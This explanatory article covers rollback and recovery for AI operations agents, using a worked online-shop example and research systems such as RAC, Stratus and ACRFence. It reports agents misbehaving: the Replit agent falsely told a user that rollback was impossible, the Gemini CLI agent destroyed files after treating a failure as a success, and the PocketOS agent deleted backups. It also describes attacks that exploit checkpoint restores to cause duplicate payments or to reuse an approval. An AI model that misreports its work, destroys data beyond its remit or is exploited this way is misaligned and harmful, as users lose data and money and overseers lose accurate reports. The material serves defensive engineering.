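Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs on many machines, makes a third method possible. Operators declare what should be running, for example six copies of version 41 of the checkout program. Kubernetes keeps comparing this declaration with what is running and corrects any difference, which engineers call reconciliation. If an agent declares version 42 and that version crashes, software can resubmit the earlier declaration, and Kubernetes works out the steps needed to replace version 42 with version 41.

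The declaration covers the shop's programs but not its data. If version 42 wrote wrong prices to the database before it crashed, the rollback won't correct them.

### Restoring a database

A database usually keeps an ordered log of every change. To restore the shop's database to a point in time, an engineer loads the last full backup and replays the log up to that moment. If a job began deleting baskets at 14:05:00, the replay stops at 14:04:59. The log has to be unbroken, because the replay can't continue past a missing piece.

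Restoring the whole database would also remove the orders that customers have placed since 14:05. The shop can instead restore a separate copy and move only the deleted baskets back into the live database.

A second live copy repeats every deletion almost at once, so it can't replace a backup. Some companies deliberately keep one copy an hour behind so they can recover quickly if somebody notices a mistake within the hour.

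### Three changes in reverse

When an agent has made several changes, software should normally undo the latest one first. Suppose the shop's agent wants new prices to appear on the pages sooner:

| Time | Change | Value saved beforehand |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14:05 | Age limit from 600 seconds to 60 | 600 |
| 14:09 | Age limit from 60 to 300, because the database is struggling | 60 |
| 14:12 | Web servers from 1,000 to 1,200 | 1,000 |

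The software keeps these records on a stack, a list from which it always takes the newest entry first. If the changes don't help, the undo runs like this:

1. The software takes the 14:12 entry and reduces the number of web servers to 1,000.
2. It takes the 14:09 entry and sets the age limit to 60.
3. It takes the 14:05 entry and sets the age limit to 600.

In the opposite order, the software would write 600 and then 60, leaving the shop with the value that had strained the database. Even the correct order briefly sets the value to 60. Since two of the entries concern the same setting, the software could skip 60 and write 600 directly.

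Order also matters when one change depends on another. If an agent creates a database table and then starts a job that writes to it, undoing both changes requires stopping the job before removing the table.

### Compensation, from sagas to agents

Compensation is much older than AI agents. A database transaction is a group of changes that must take effect together or not at all. A long transaction holds database resources while it runs, which delays shorter ones. *SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposed splitting a long transaction into a sequence of short ones, called a saga. If a step fails, the system runs compensating transactions to amend the steps that already went through.

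An order in the shop could be a saga with three steps: reserve a kettle, charge the customer and book a courier. If no courier is available, the shop refunds the charge and then releases the kettle. Until then, the first two steps are visible to everyone else, so another customer may find the kettle out of stock.

According to *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions*, compensation undoes a transaction's effects semantically, without physically restoring the earlier state. The resulting state must be consistent, but it may differ from the one that would exist if the original transaction had never run. In the shop example, the first customer has been refunded, but the second may have bought a kettle elsewhere.

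arc42's *saga pattern*, an entry in a guide to software quality, recommends making every step and every compensation idempotent, because messages between systems can arrive twice. Actions that nobody can retract, such as emails, belong late in the sequence. If a compensation fails, the coordinating software tries again, and it calls a person if the failure is permanent.

A programmer who writes a saga knows its steps in advance, whereas an agent chooses them as it runs. Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, therefore pair each tool with its opposite, such as "book flight" with "cancel flight". Ordinary software then puts the compensations together after a failure:

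1. Before each tool call, RAC writes the call and its inputs to a permanent log, and adds the result afterwards.
2. If a call fails and the fault looks temporary, RAC tries again. If that doesn't help, it asks a language model for an alternative.
3. If the alternative fails too, RAC works back through the log from the newest call and runs the opposite of each one. It takes the details it needs, such as a booking reference, from the log.
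4. RAC gives the agent a summary of what happened, and the agent continues from there.

Developers can specify the pairs in the agent's settings or in the MCP descriptions of the tools. If neither contains a pair, RAC uses a language model to find one. Perera and colleagues used this last method in most of their tests.

One test required an agent to book flights for three people. The third booking always failed, so the agent had to cancel the first two. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the agent using RAC cancelled them in two of three runs, and the same kind of agent without RAC never did. With the stronger GPT-5.4, neither agent succeeded in any of three runs, which Perera and colleagues attribute to hallucination. Three runs are too few to compare the models, but the failures show that a log and a way to match actions with their undo actions don't guarantee that a change will be undone.

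A system can also keep performing compensations that aren't needed. SagaLLM, an earlier system, has a language model plan the task and its compensations together. In a scheduling test with a permanently broken machine and no limit on spending, SagaLLM kept making new plans and performed about 34,000 unnecessary compensations. A shop that compensates by issuing refunds should cap them as strictly as it caps charges.

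If RAC finds no compensating action for a tool, it assumes that the tool has no side effects, which is a limitation for an operations agent. Perera and colleagues chose this because many harmless actions, such as printing a line of text, have no opposite, and raising an error each time would interrupt normal work. But a tool that emails invoices has no opposite either, so RAC could skip it and still finish the rollback. Waghmare and Sufi's rule, which treats an unrecognised action as irreversible, is safer in production.

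RAC also rolls back everything in its log. If the shop's agent corrected a price and then failed to book a courier, RAC would undo the correction too. The shop could avoid this by keeping a separate log for each task.

### Rewind, repair, replay

Brown and Patterson (2003), in *Undo for Operators*, wanted to give administrators something like the undo command in a word processor. Their prototype was an email server, and the operators were people. Suppose an administrator sets up a spam filter badly and it throws away good messages for a day. Restoring yesterday's backup would remove the bad filter, but also everything that arrived or changed since. Their method has three stages:

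1. Rewind: the administrator returns all stored data, including the operating system, to a snapshot from before the mistake.
2. Repair: the administrator corrects the filter, or makes any other change that might help.
3. Replay: the system repeats every delivery and every user's action since the snapshot, this time with the corrected filter.

To undo a bad change by replaying users' requests, the system has to record what users asked for rather than what the faulty server did. A program between the users and the server logs each request, such as "delete this message", before the server handles it. If a bad filter discarded a message, the message is still in the log, and the corrected filter lets it through during the replay. The same code carries out requests in normal operation and during a replay, so any bugs in it are likely to show up before an emergency.

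The prototype's storage could hold only 31 snapshots. The software took one as often as every ten minutes and deleted older ones selectively, so the snapshots covered up to a month, with as many as 20 from the past day. This pattern would suit the shop too, because operators notice most mistakes quickly but a few only after weeks.

A replay can change something a user has already seen. For example, the corrected filter may remove a message that somebody read yesterday. The system compares the replay's output with the original and, if a message is missing or different, puts an explanation in the user's mailbox. If a user deleted a message after reading it and the replay changes its content, the system can cancel the deletion and let the user decide again whether to keep it.

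Brown and Patterson also found a way to postpone an irreversible effect. When their server can't deliver a message, it immediately notifies the sender that it will keep trying, and typically waits four hours before reporting a final failure. If a wrong setting caused the problem, the administrator can correct it before then and deliver the message. After the final report, the system no longer delivers the message, because the sender may already have reacted to the failure.

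The shop could hold its invoice emails for an hour in the same way. If the job runs twice, staff can delete the second batch before customers receive it.

Replaying the shop's orders would be harder than replaying email. Each order would have to reuse its original idempotency key. If the repair changed a kettle's price from 35 to 40, the replayed charge wouldn't match the original, and the shop would need a rule for handling the difference, such as honouring the price the customer paid. The logging program must also be able to interpret every kind of request it records. Brown and Patterson defined 13 kinds for email, and the email-specific part of their system took one person about two months.

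### How Stratus undoes and retries

Stratus (Chen, Pan and colleagues, *STRATUS*, 2025), which had the highest repair rate in the SREGym benchmark, combines several of these ideas. It divides the work among four agents that detect a failure, diagnose it, repair it and, if necessary, undo the repair. The detection and diagnosis agents have read-only access. Under a rule called transactional no-regression, a failed repair must not leave the system under repair worse than it was before.

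To apply this rule, Stratus needs a number for how bad things are. Chen and colleagues define severity as

μ = w₁ · A + w₂ · V + w₃ · L

A is the number of active alerts, V the number of broken service commitments (for example, that pages load within a second) and L the number of unhealthy machines. Each has a positive weight w. If the whole system is down, severity is infinite. A repair then takes five steps:

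1. The repair agent takes a lock, so that only one agent at a time can change the system.
2. It records the current state as a checkpoint.
3. It runs at most 20 commands.
4. It measures severity again and keeps the changes if severity hasn't risen.
5. If severity has risen, the undo agent restores the checkpoint, and Stratus can try another repair.

In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, the agent moves programs off a faulty machine, and severity goes from 12 to 18 and then to 9. With invented weights of 1, 3 and 2, this could happen as follows:

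| Moment | Alerts | Broken commitments | Unhealthy machines | Severity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the repair | 4 | 2 | 1 | 4 + 6 + 2 = 12 |
| During the move | 5 | 3 | 2 | 5 + 9 + 4 = 18 |
| After the last command | 3 | 2 | 0 | 3 + 6 + 0 = 9 |

The repair stays because 9 is less than 12. In another example, the agent installs a bad version of a program and severity rises from 15 to 30, so the undo agent brings severity back to 15.

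Reading the system doesn't change it. A repair that stays leaves severity no higher than it was, and a repair that fails returns the system to its earlier state, so severity between repairs can never exceed its initial value, however many attempts the agent makes.

The proof depends on an exact undo, so Stratus tries to allow only actions it can reverse. It moves files to a backup volume instead of deleting them, and it refuses to delete a whole Kubernetes namespace (a named group of resources). It saves each object's earlier state on a stack like the shop's, and the undo agent works through this stack mechanically.

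Chen and colleagues tested three versions on 13 faults from a benchmark called AIOpsLab:

| Version | Faults repaired | Average time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Undo after each failed attempt, up to nine retries | 9 of 13 | 812 seconds |
| Retries without undo | 3 of 13 | 1,222 seconds |
| One attempt | 2 of 13 | 73 seconds |

Retrying without undo helped very little, because each attempt had to deal with the original fault and the leftovers of earlier repairs.

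The size of this advantage is uncertain. The test had only 13 faults, so each one changes the success rate by almost eight percentage points. The full version's success rate also fell as low as 33% when the researchers changed how much randomness the model used. On a second benchmark, ITBench, Stratus repaired 9 of 18 faults with or without the ability to undo its changes. In eight of those problems, restarting programs was enough to make the artificial fault disappear, which left little room for undo to help.

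The experiment used the August 2024 release of GPT-4o, so its results are dated. A newer model may choose the right repair first more often and need undo less. The comparison between the three versions is still useful because they all used the same model.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The rule limits severity between repairs, but not during them. While severity is at 18, other agents can't see it, but customers may be unable to pay. The limit of 20 commands doesn't limit how long this lasts either, because a single command can restart a slow program.

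Severity can also miss the most serious damage. If an agent deletes 85,000 baskets to relieve a struggling database, no machine becomes unhealthy and some alerts may clear. If they do, severity falls and Stratus would keep the change, unless its filter had already blocked the deletion. Because severity is a total, it can also fall when a change fixes several minor problems but causes a serious one. With the weights above, clearing four minor alerts and breaking one service commitment lowers severity by one, even if that commitment concerns the checkout.

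Stratus can also miss delayed damage because it measures severity soon after the repair. It would have passed GitHub's shortened cache refresh time, which took two days to cause trouble. The measurement can change for unrelated reasons too. A harmful change may look harmless if traffic drops in the evening, and Stratus may undo a good repair if a colleague's release fails at the same moment. The lock doesn't prevent such overlaps because it applies only to Stratus's own agents.

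Chen and colleagues concede that a change can't always be undone exactly, particularly when it affects an application's own data or something outside the system. Clearing a cache is a simple example, so a strict version of the rule would stop the shop's agent from clearing even the kettle's entry, though the database would replace it within a second. The shop would have to allow compensation for such actions, and the proof would then no longer hold exactly.

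Even an imperfect undo is rare in research on agents. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 435 works, mostly about agents that keep information from one task to the next. Only 27 offered any form of rollback, while 269 dealt with retrieving stored information. None reported how often recovery succeeded after stored information was corrupted, or what resources it took.

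The figure of 27 is an estimate. When a second person classified about half of the works, the two classifiers agreed on only 11 of the 19 that either had marked as offering rollback. Some of the 27 only restore an agent's own memory, so fewer can undo an effect outside the agent, such as a payment. But Ding and colleagues searched specifically for work on rollback, so a poorly targeted search is unlikely to explain why they found so little. Their survey doesn't show how many commercial operations agents have an undo feature.

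### Backups that the agent can't reach

Rollback software can't work if the agent can delete what the software needs, as happened with the attached backups at PocketOS. In *Remediation*, Vanlightly writes that the basic requirements for recovering from an agent's mistakes include secure, read-only backups, logs of every operation, and storage that keeps old versions of data.

The shop should therefore store its backups in a separate account that none of the agent's credentials can open. The program that writes the backups should be able to add new ones but not change or delete old ones. The storage service can enforce this by refusing all deletions for, say, 30 days, even from an administrator. The shop should protect the encryption keys in the same way, since an encrypted backup can't be restored without its key.

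Someone also has to practise restoring the backups. A backup program can report success every night while leaving out a new table, and the shop may find out only when it needs that table. In a monthly drill, an engineer could load the backup on a separate machine, replay the log to a randomly chosen minute, and compare the number of orders with the payment company's records. The test machine must not be able to send emails or charge cards, because a restored invoice job might otherwise bill real customers.

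A drill also shows how old the newest usable backup is and how long a restore takes. PocketOS first had to restore a three-month-old backup, a problem its founder would probably have noticed by practising a restore in March.

### How fast, and how much the shop can lose

Engineers set two targets for a restore. The recovery time objective is how long the service may be unavailable, and the recovery point objective is how much recent data the company is willing to lose, measured in time. Ding and colleagues found no work on persistent agents that quantified either.

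The second target determines how often the shop must save its data. The shop takes 40,000 orders a day, about 28 a minute. With only a nightly backup, it could lose up to 40,000 orders. If it also copies the database's log to the separate account every five minutes, it could lose about 140. Losing a day's abandoned baskets may be acceptable.

To check the first target, the shop adds up the stages of a restore. Suppose an agent destroys the database at 2 p.m., the last full backup is from midnight, and the database holds two terabytes:

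| Stage | Time |
| --- | --- |
| Notice the problem and decide to restore | 10 minutes |
| Copy the backup at 500 megabytes a second | 67 minutes |
| Replay 14 hours of changes at 20 times the original speed | 42 minutes |
| Check the result | 20 minutes |
| Total | 139 minutes |

The shop would miss a two-hour target. With a full backup every four hours, the replay would take at most 12 minutes and the whole restore at most 109 minutes.

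To recover much faster, the shop would need a copy of the database that is already loaded, such as the one that runs an hour behind. That would save the 67 minutes of copying, worth about 20,000 per restore if an outage costs 300 a minute. A copy that costs 1,000 a month pays for itself only if the shop needs it at least once every 20 months. If long outages also drive some customers away for good, the copy would be worthwhile even if the shop needed it less often.

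### Who should start the rollback

The misunderstanding that caused an agent's mistake can also spoil its attempt at recovery, even though the agent knows what it has just changed and can react within seconds. Vanlightly recounts a case in which a user asked Google's coding agent, Gemini CLI, to move some files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent treated it as a success. It then moved the files one by one to the nonexistent folder, which destroyed them. When the user asked it to reverse this, the agent looked for the files in a place that had never existed. In the Replit case, the agent wrongly told its user that a rollback was impossible.

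Vanlightly concludes that recovery may have to depend on separate systems and people instead of the agent's own repairs. In the shop, monitoring software that runs independently of the agent could restore a setting or turn off a flag as soon as errors exceed a fixed limit. An unnecessary rollback usually does little harm. The agent may also request a rollback, but it shouldn't be able to block or delay one.

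A person should decide whether to run a full database restore or issue a large batch of refunds, because both can do considerable harm if the diagnosis is wrong. That person needs to see which changes the rollback would reverse, which it would leave in place, and how many recent orders it would affect.

But people make mistakes too, especially when they rarely do the work. In *Rewind, Repair, Replay* (2002), Brown and Patterson warned that automated systems still reach unusual states that need a person. These are the most obscure problems and the ones people are most likely to get wrong, and with automation people have often lost their daily practice with the system. Restore drills give the shop's engineers some of that practice.

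The software that carries out a rollback needs its own credential, no matter who starts the rollback. If the agent's permission to change the age limit expires after ten minutes and the errors appear after twelve, the agent's token can no longer restore the old value. The rollback software's credential should last longer, but it should let the software write back only values it has recorded itself.

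## When does rollback fail?

A rollback can finish without an error and still leave an online shop worse off than the original mistake did. Restoring the system to an earlier state can erase orders that customers have placed and changes that colleagues have made since then, and it can't unsend emails.

### Later work disappears

Waghmare and Sufi, who proposed the five reversibility classes, tested this problem on text files. An agent edited a file, and in some tests another writer then edited it too. Software tried to remove the agent's edit in one of three ways:

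| Later edit by someone else | Restore the whole saved file | Restore only if nobody has changed the file since | Three-way merge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Original returns | Original returns | Original returns |
| In a different paragraph | Later edit lost | No restore, later edit kept | Agent's edit removed, later edit kept |
| On the same line | Later edit lost | No restore, later edit kept | No restore, later edit kept |

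To undo an agent's edit, a three-way merge compares the file as it was before the edit, just after it, and now. This lets it reverse only the lines that the agent changed. If someone else has since changed one of those lines, the software can't determine which version is right, so it stops, and the mistake stays in the file until a person chooses which text to keep.

Ordinary undo commands also failed to fully restore the earlier state. In one Git case, an agent committed a change and a colleague then committed another. Undoing the latest commit removed the colleague's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place, though the colleague's file was still on disk. When the agent's commit had completed a merge, undoing it restored the files but lost Git's record that a merge was in progress.

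In one test in SQLite, a small database program, an agent created a table and someone else added a row to it. Undoing the agent's action deleted the table along with the new row. The database then matched its earlier state exactly, so a check that compared only the states before the action and after the undo would have missed the loss. In another test, deleting a table with automatic numbering left an empty internal table behind.

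A conditional reverse update worked better. It writes the old value back only if the record still contains the agent's value. In the shop, that would mean "set the age limit to 600 if it is still 3,000". The update preserved later changes to other rows and did nothing when someone had changed the same row.

The tests used small artificial files and databases, and every later edit was complete before the undo began, so they don't show what happens when a customer places an order during the undo. The shop should therefore do the comparison and the write in one indivisible step, as with the guards for restarting a job.

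### Good changes go with the bad one

Suppose version 42 of a shop's checkout program introduced a fault, version 47 closed a security hole, and nobody notices the fault until the shop is running version 50. Returning to version 41 removes the fault but reopens the hole.

Papapanagiotou and colleagues call this the "Intervening Pull Request Problem", after the pull requests in which programmers propose changes to code. It gets worse as AI tools speed up programming, and some organisations aim to become up to four times as productive. If each later change has a 5% chance of being essential to the shop, rolling back past three of them has a 14% chance of removing at least one essential change, and rolling back past twelve has a 46% chance.

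Google's engineers want to rely heavily on feature flags because turning one off leaves later changes in place. AWS also recommends flags in its deployment guidance. But a flag helps only if someone has already put the faulty code behind it.

Without a flag, the shop can fix forward, which means releasing a version 51 that corrects the fault and keeps every change since version 42. Google's engineers want AI to write and deploy such patches automatically, but their paper only proposes this and gives no results.

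The main objection to a hurried fix is that it is new code, whereas version 41 has already run in production. Some of the rushed security patches of November 2026 caused outages, and agents in the Incident-Arena tests often spoiled their own repairs. Google isolates the agent that writes code from the one that writes the tests or reviews the result, so that one misunderstanding doesn't affect both.

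The shop could also reverse only the change made in version 42. This works if no later change depends on that one, but it still creates a combination of code that nobody has run before.

In the shop's case, I would turn off the flag if there is one. Without a flag, I would roll back if the fault is doing serious harm and none of the later changes is essential. If a later change is essential, I would fix forward, releasing the fix to 1% of customers first, even if only briefly.

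### The effect has left the system

Vanlightly points out that an email can't be unread once someone has read it. Disclosed data is worse, because sending a correction doesn't help. Waghmare and Sufi treat deliberate disclosure to outsiders as irreversible even if the sender can delete the message, because restoring a backup can't change what the message's readers know.

If the agent emails the shop's customer list to a supplier, the shop can warn the customers and ask the supplier to delete the list, but it can't verify that every copy is gone. A leaked password is easier to deal with, because changing it makes the leaked copy useless.

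Lost money can be recovered, though sometimes at a huge cost. On 1 August 2012, faulty trading software at the US firm Knight Capital sent more than 4 million orders to the stock market while trying to fill 212 customer orders. No AI agent was involved. The US Securities and Exchange Commission found that Knight had left a defective, unused function in its software for years and then made a mistake when deploying new code.

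Stopping the software didn't cancel the trades. Courthouse News reports that Knight had traded more than 397 million shares and was left with unwanted positions worth several billion dollars. Knight eventually lost more than $460 million, and restoring its computers to their exact state that morning would not have recovered any of it.

The best protection is to delay such effects. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites work in which software reduced irreversible mistakes by holding an agent's external actions in a buffer and checking them before release. The shop can delay invoices this way, but a customer at the checkout won't wait an hour for a payment to go through.

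For effects that can't wait, Ding and colleagues recommend linking each one to the records that justified it. If a price later turns out to be wrong, a shop can find every payment that used it without searching all its orders, and compensate those customers.

### The agent goes back but the world doesn't

Many agent frameworks, the software that connects a model to its tools, let an operator rewind an agent to a checkpoint. This restores the agent's conversation, but the bank still has its record of the payment. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ACRFence*, show how this can go wrong:

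1. A user asks an agent to send $500 to Bob. The agent makes up a random reference number, and the bank transfers the money.
2. The agent asks a service that Bob controls to confirm receipt. The service sends a malformed reply, which crashes the agent.
3. The framework restores the agent to a checkpoint from before the transfer.
4. The agent sends $500 again with a new reference number. The bank finds no match, so it pays a second time.

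In a test with the model Qwen3-32B running in Claude Code and a simulated bank, all ten trials with a restore produced a duplicate payment, and none of the ten without a restore did. Bob, the payee, could cause a crash on purpose, and each further crash could bring him another $500.

The bank's protection against duplicates failed because the restored agent didn't repeat its original request exactly. A model can produce different text from the same input even when its settings minimise randomness. The shop avoids this failure if software derives each charge's idempotency key from the order number.

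ACRFence is a proposal for tools without such keys. Software between the agent and its tools would log every irreversible call. After a restore, a second model would compare each new call with the log:

| New call | Response |
| --- | --- |
| Same intent, such as $500 to Bob with a new reference | Return the recorded result without paying again |
| Different intent, such as $500 to Alice | Block the call until the agent explicitly starts a new branch of work |
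| Reuse of a one-time approval | Warn the agent before the call |

Zheng and colleagues tested the attacks but haven't built ACRFence, and they acknowledge that the second model could misjudge a call. For example, if a user wanted to pay Bob $500 twice, the model might mistake the second payment for an unintended repeat.

Rolling back an agent can also make a used one-time approval usable again. In the paper's example, a manager approves the deletion of Alice's data, and the agent deletes it. A dishonest employee then rewinds the agent to just after the approval and tells it to delete Bob's data instead. Both attempts to reuse an approval succeeded when the server checked only the approval's digital signature, but failed when the server kept a list of used approvals, a much simpler safeguard than ACRFence.

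Frameworks also repeat work when no model is involved. *Resume Means Resume* (Khan, 2026) tested five frameworks with ordinary programs in place of a model. According to its documentation, CrewAI resumes without repeating completed work, but in the test it ran completed steps again. LangGraph avoided repeats after a pause for approval but repeated recorded work after the operating system killed the program. When several processes resumed from the same approval at once, nearly all of them carried out the approved action.

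Khan fixed this last fault by making each process claim the approval in a shared store before doing anything. One process continued, and the store rejected the other claims.

Rewinding can also leave data from an abandoned attempt in the model's prefix cache. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports that such data changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 audited cases, even though the abandoned text was no longer in the request. A complete rollback must therefore clear this data as well as the conversation history and anything the agent wrote to its long-term memory.

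*Safe to Resume?* (2026) describes AgentRewind, a system that saves the agent's context together with the environment it works in. This helps undo changes to local files, but the checkpoint doesn't include external systems such as a bank.

### The revert can't reach the broken machines

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers that ran its software. It was an ordinary update, and no AI agent sent it. The software expected 20 input fields but the update supplied 21, so the software read memory it shouldn't have and crashed Windows.

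According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company released the update at 04:09 UTC and reverted it at 05:27. Computers that connected after that were unaffected. But Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update had already affected 8.5 million Windows computers, less than 1% of the total.

The correct file was available after 78 minutes, but many machines crashed again before they could download it. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) advised customers to restart them on a wired network, which connects faster than Wi-Fi. If that failed, somebody had to repair the machine by hand, and might also need a recovery key if it was encrypted. CrowdStrike introduced automated repair methods on 22 July, and about 99% of its Windows software was back online by 29 July.

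A Windows computer that repeatedly fails to start can now load a separate recovery system, connect to the internet and look for a repair, according to Microsoft's *Quick machine recovery*. The feature isn't guaranteed to work, and Microsoft leaves it off by default on computers that companies manage, although CrowdStrike's customers were largely companies. Miller (2025), in *Windows Quick Machine Recovery Could Alleviate Future CrowdStrike-Style Outages*, adds that Microsoft must first publish a fix, because the feature doesn't roll the computer back.

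The shop's agent could cause a similar failure with a network setting that cuts the shop's web servers off from the configuration store. The rollback software would write the old value to the store, but no server would receive it. Each server should therefore return to its saved copy of the last good value unless it receives confirmation within, say, five minutes, so that it can recover without a connection to the store.

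Even reverting the change on every server may not end the outage, because an overload can sustain itself after its trigger is gone (a metastable failure).

### The old version can't read the new data

Rollback can fail when a faulty version of a program leaves behind data that the previous version can't use. Amazon's *Ensuring rollback safety during deployments* lists changes to how programs store or exchange data as the most common reason its teams can't roll back. For example, if a new version compresses the files it saves, the old one can't read them.

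Changing a single number can make a rollback fail. Amazon gives the example of two servers that signal each other every five seconds to show they are running. If one server's interval rises to ten seconds, the other may treat it as failed and close the connection. During a gradual rollout or rollback, this can happen across thousands of servers.

Amazon's solution is to make such changes in two releases. Suppose the shop wants to store its orders in a new format:

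| Version | Formats it can read | Format it writes | Safe rollback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60 | Old | Old | Starting point |
| 61 | Old and new | Old | To 60 |
| 62 | Old and new | New | To 61, but not to 60 |

The shop first installs version 61 on every server and checks that it hasn't missed any. It installs version 62 only after waiting long enough to be reasonably sure that it won't need version 60 again. At Amazon, this wait is typically a few days. Later versions must still read the old format until software has converted every old order.

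This slows down releases, and it helps only if somebody recognises that a change affects the format. Amazon's engineers therefore test for the problem by installing a new version on about half the servers in a test system, then on the rest, and finally rolling it back while simulated traffic continues. An earlier test system missed a fault because each service had only one server, so the old and new versions never ran together.

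Amazon's DynamoDB team rolls its software back on purpose before each deployment, because the state after a rollback may differ from the state before the upgrade (quoted in Willison, 2022).

### Nobody notices until the backup has gone

Rollback can fail when nobody notices a fault until every backup made before it has expired. *Data Integrity*, a chapter of Google's book on site reliability engineering, describes a study of 19 data recoveries at the company. The hardest involved slight corruption or deletion that engineers discovered weeks or months after releasing the bug that caused it.

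Suppose a shop's clean-up job wrongly deletes ten customer records a minute, and the shop keeps backups for 30 days. If someone notices after 35 days, the job has deleted 504,000 records. The oldest backup was made five days after the deletions began, so it can't restore the 72,000 records deleted before then.

The other 432,000 are still in at least one backup, and the shop has to merge them into the current database. Changes to the database's structure since the backup can make this harder or make the old backup unusable.

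Keeping backups longer helps but costs more. Google describes a compromise in which a company keeps frequent, expensive snapshots for a few days and cheaper copies for longer. It also recommends soft deletion, in which software hides a deleted record from users but doesn't destroy it until later. Common delays are 15 to 60 days, and in Google's experience, most account hijackings and data problems are discovered within 60 days.

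Soft deletion works only if every interface that can delete data applies it. At PocketOS, the agent used an older interface that skipped the hosting company's 48-hour delay. Longer delays also conflict with privacy, because customers who ask the shop to delete their data expect it to do so within a reasonable time. If the shop later restores an old backup, it has to repeat those deletions.

Finding the fault sooner avoids much of this trouble. Gmail runs daily checks on its data, which its developers rely on to detect inconsistencies within 24 hours. The shop could check each night that every order still belongs to an existing customer. Such checks use a lot of computing power, and if they are too strict, they raise so many false alarms that engineers abandon them. Google recommends checking only for errors that would be devastating to users.

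### A price setting, from 10:00 to 10:40

Suppose the shop's web server multiplies every price in the database by a setting called the price multiplier. At 10:00, an operations agent changes the multiplier from 1.00 to 1.10, a value meant for the test copy. At 10:40, monitoring software detects the mistake and the rollback software sets it back to 1.00.

In those 40 minutes, the shop took 1,120 orders. The average order cost 55 when it should have cost 50. The checkout charged 120 of these customers immediately, and the nightly invoice job hasn't yet charged the other 1,000. At 10:20, a colleague lowered the price of a toaster in the database.

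Restoring the whole database to 9:59 would erase all 1,120 orders and the toaster's new price. The shop would then have money from 120 customers and no record of what they bought. The records need different treatment:

| Record | What the shop should do | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Price multiplier | Restore it to 1.00 | The rollback software saved the old value |
| Totals of the 1,000 unpaid orders | Restore them to the normal price | Nobody has paid yet |
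| The 120 payments | Compensate with refunds averaging 5 | The money has already moved |
| The 1,120 confirmation emails | Compensate with a correction | Customers may have read them |
| Items ordered, addresses and stock counts | Keep them | Customers still expect their goods |
| The toaster's new price | Keep it | The colleague's change was correct |
| Logs of the changes and payments | Keep them | Staff need them to find and check the affected orders |

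The recovery then runs in this order:

1. The rollback software restores the multiplier, but only if it is still 1.10, in case someone has already corrected it.
2. Staff end the agent's task. If they restored the agent from a checkpoint taken at 9:58, it might set the multiplier to 1.10 again.
3. They hold that night's invoice job until the totals are right.
4. Software selects every order that used the multiplier 1.10. Each order needs to store this value, because the time alone is unreliable if some servers received the change later than others.
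5. It recalculates the unpaid orders from their current contents, since a customer may have removed an item at 10:35.
6. It refunds the customers who have paid, with a fixed key for each order so that a crash can't cause a second refund.
7. It sends each customer one email with the corrected price, and staff release the invoice job.

If no customer has changed or cancelled an order, the corrections should add up to 5,600, with 5,000 taken off the unpaid totals and 600 in refunds. Some other customers probably saw a kettle at 44 instead of 40 and left without buying it, so the shop has no orders from them to correct.
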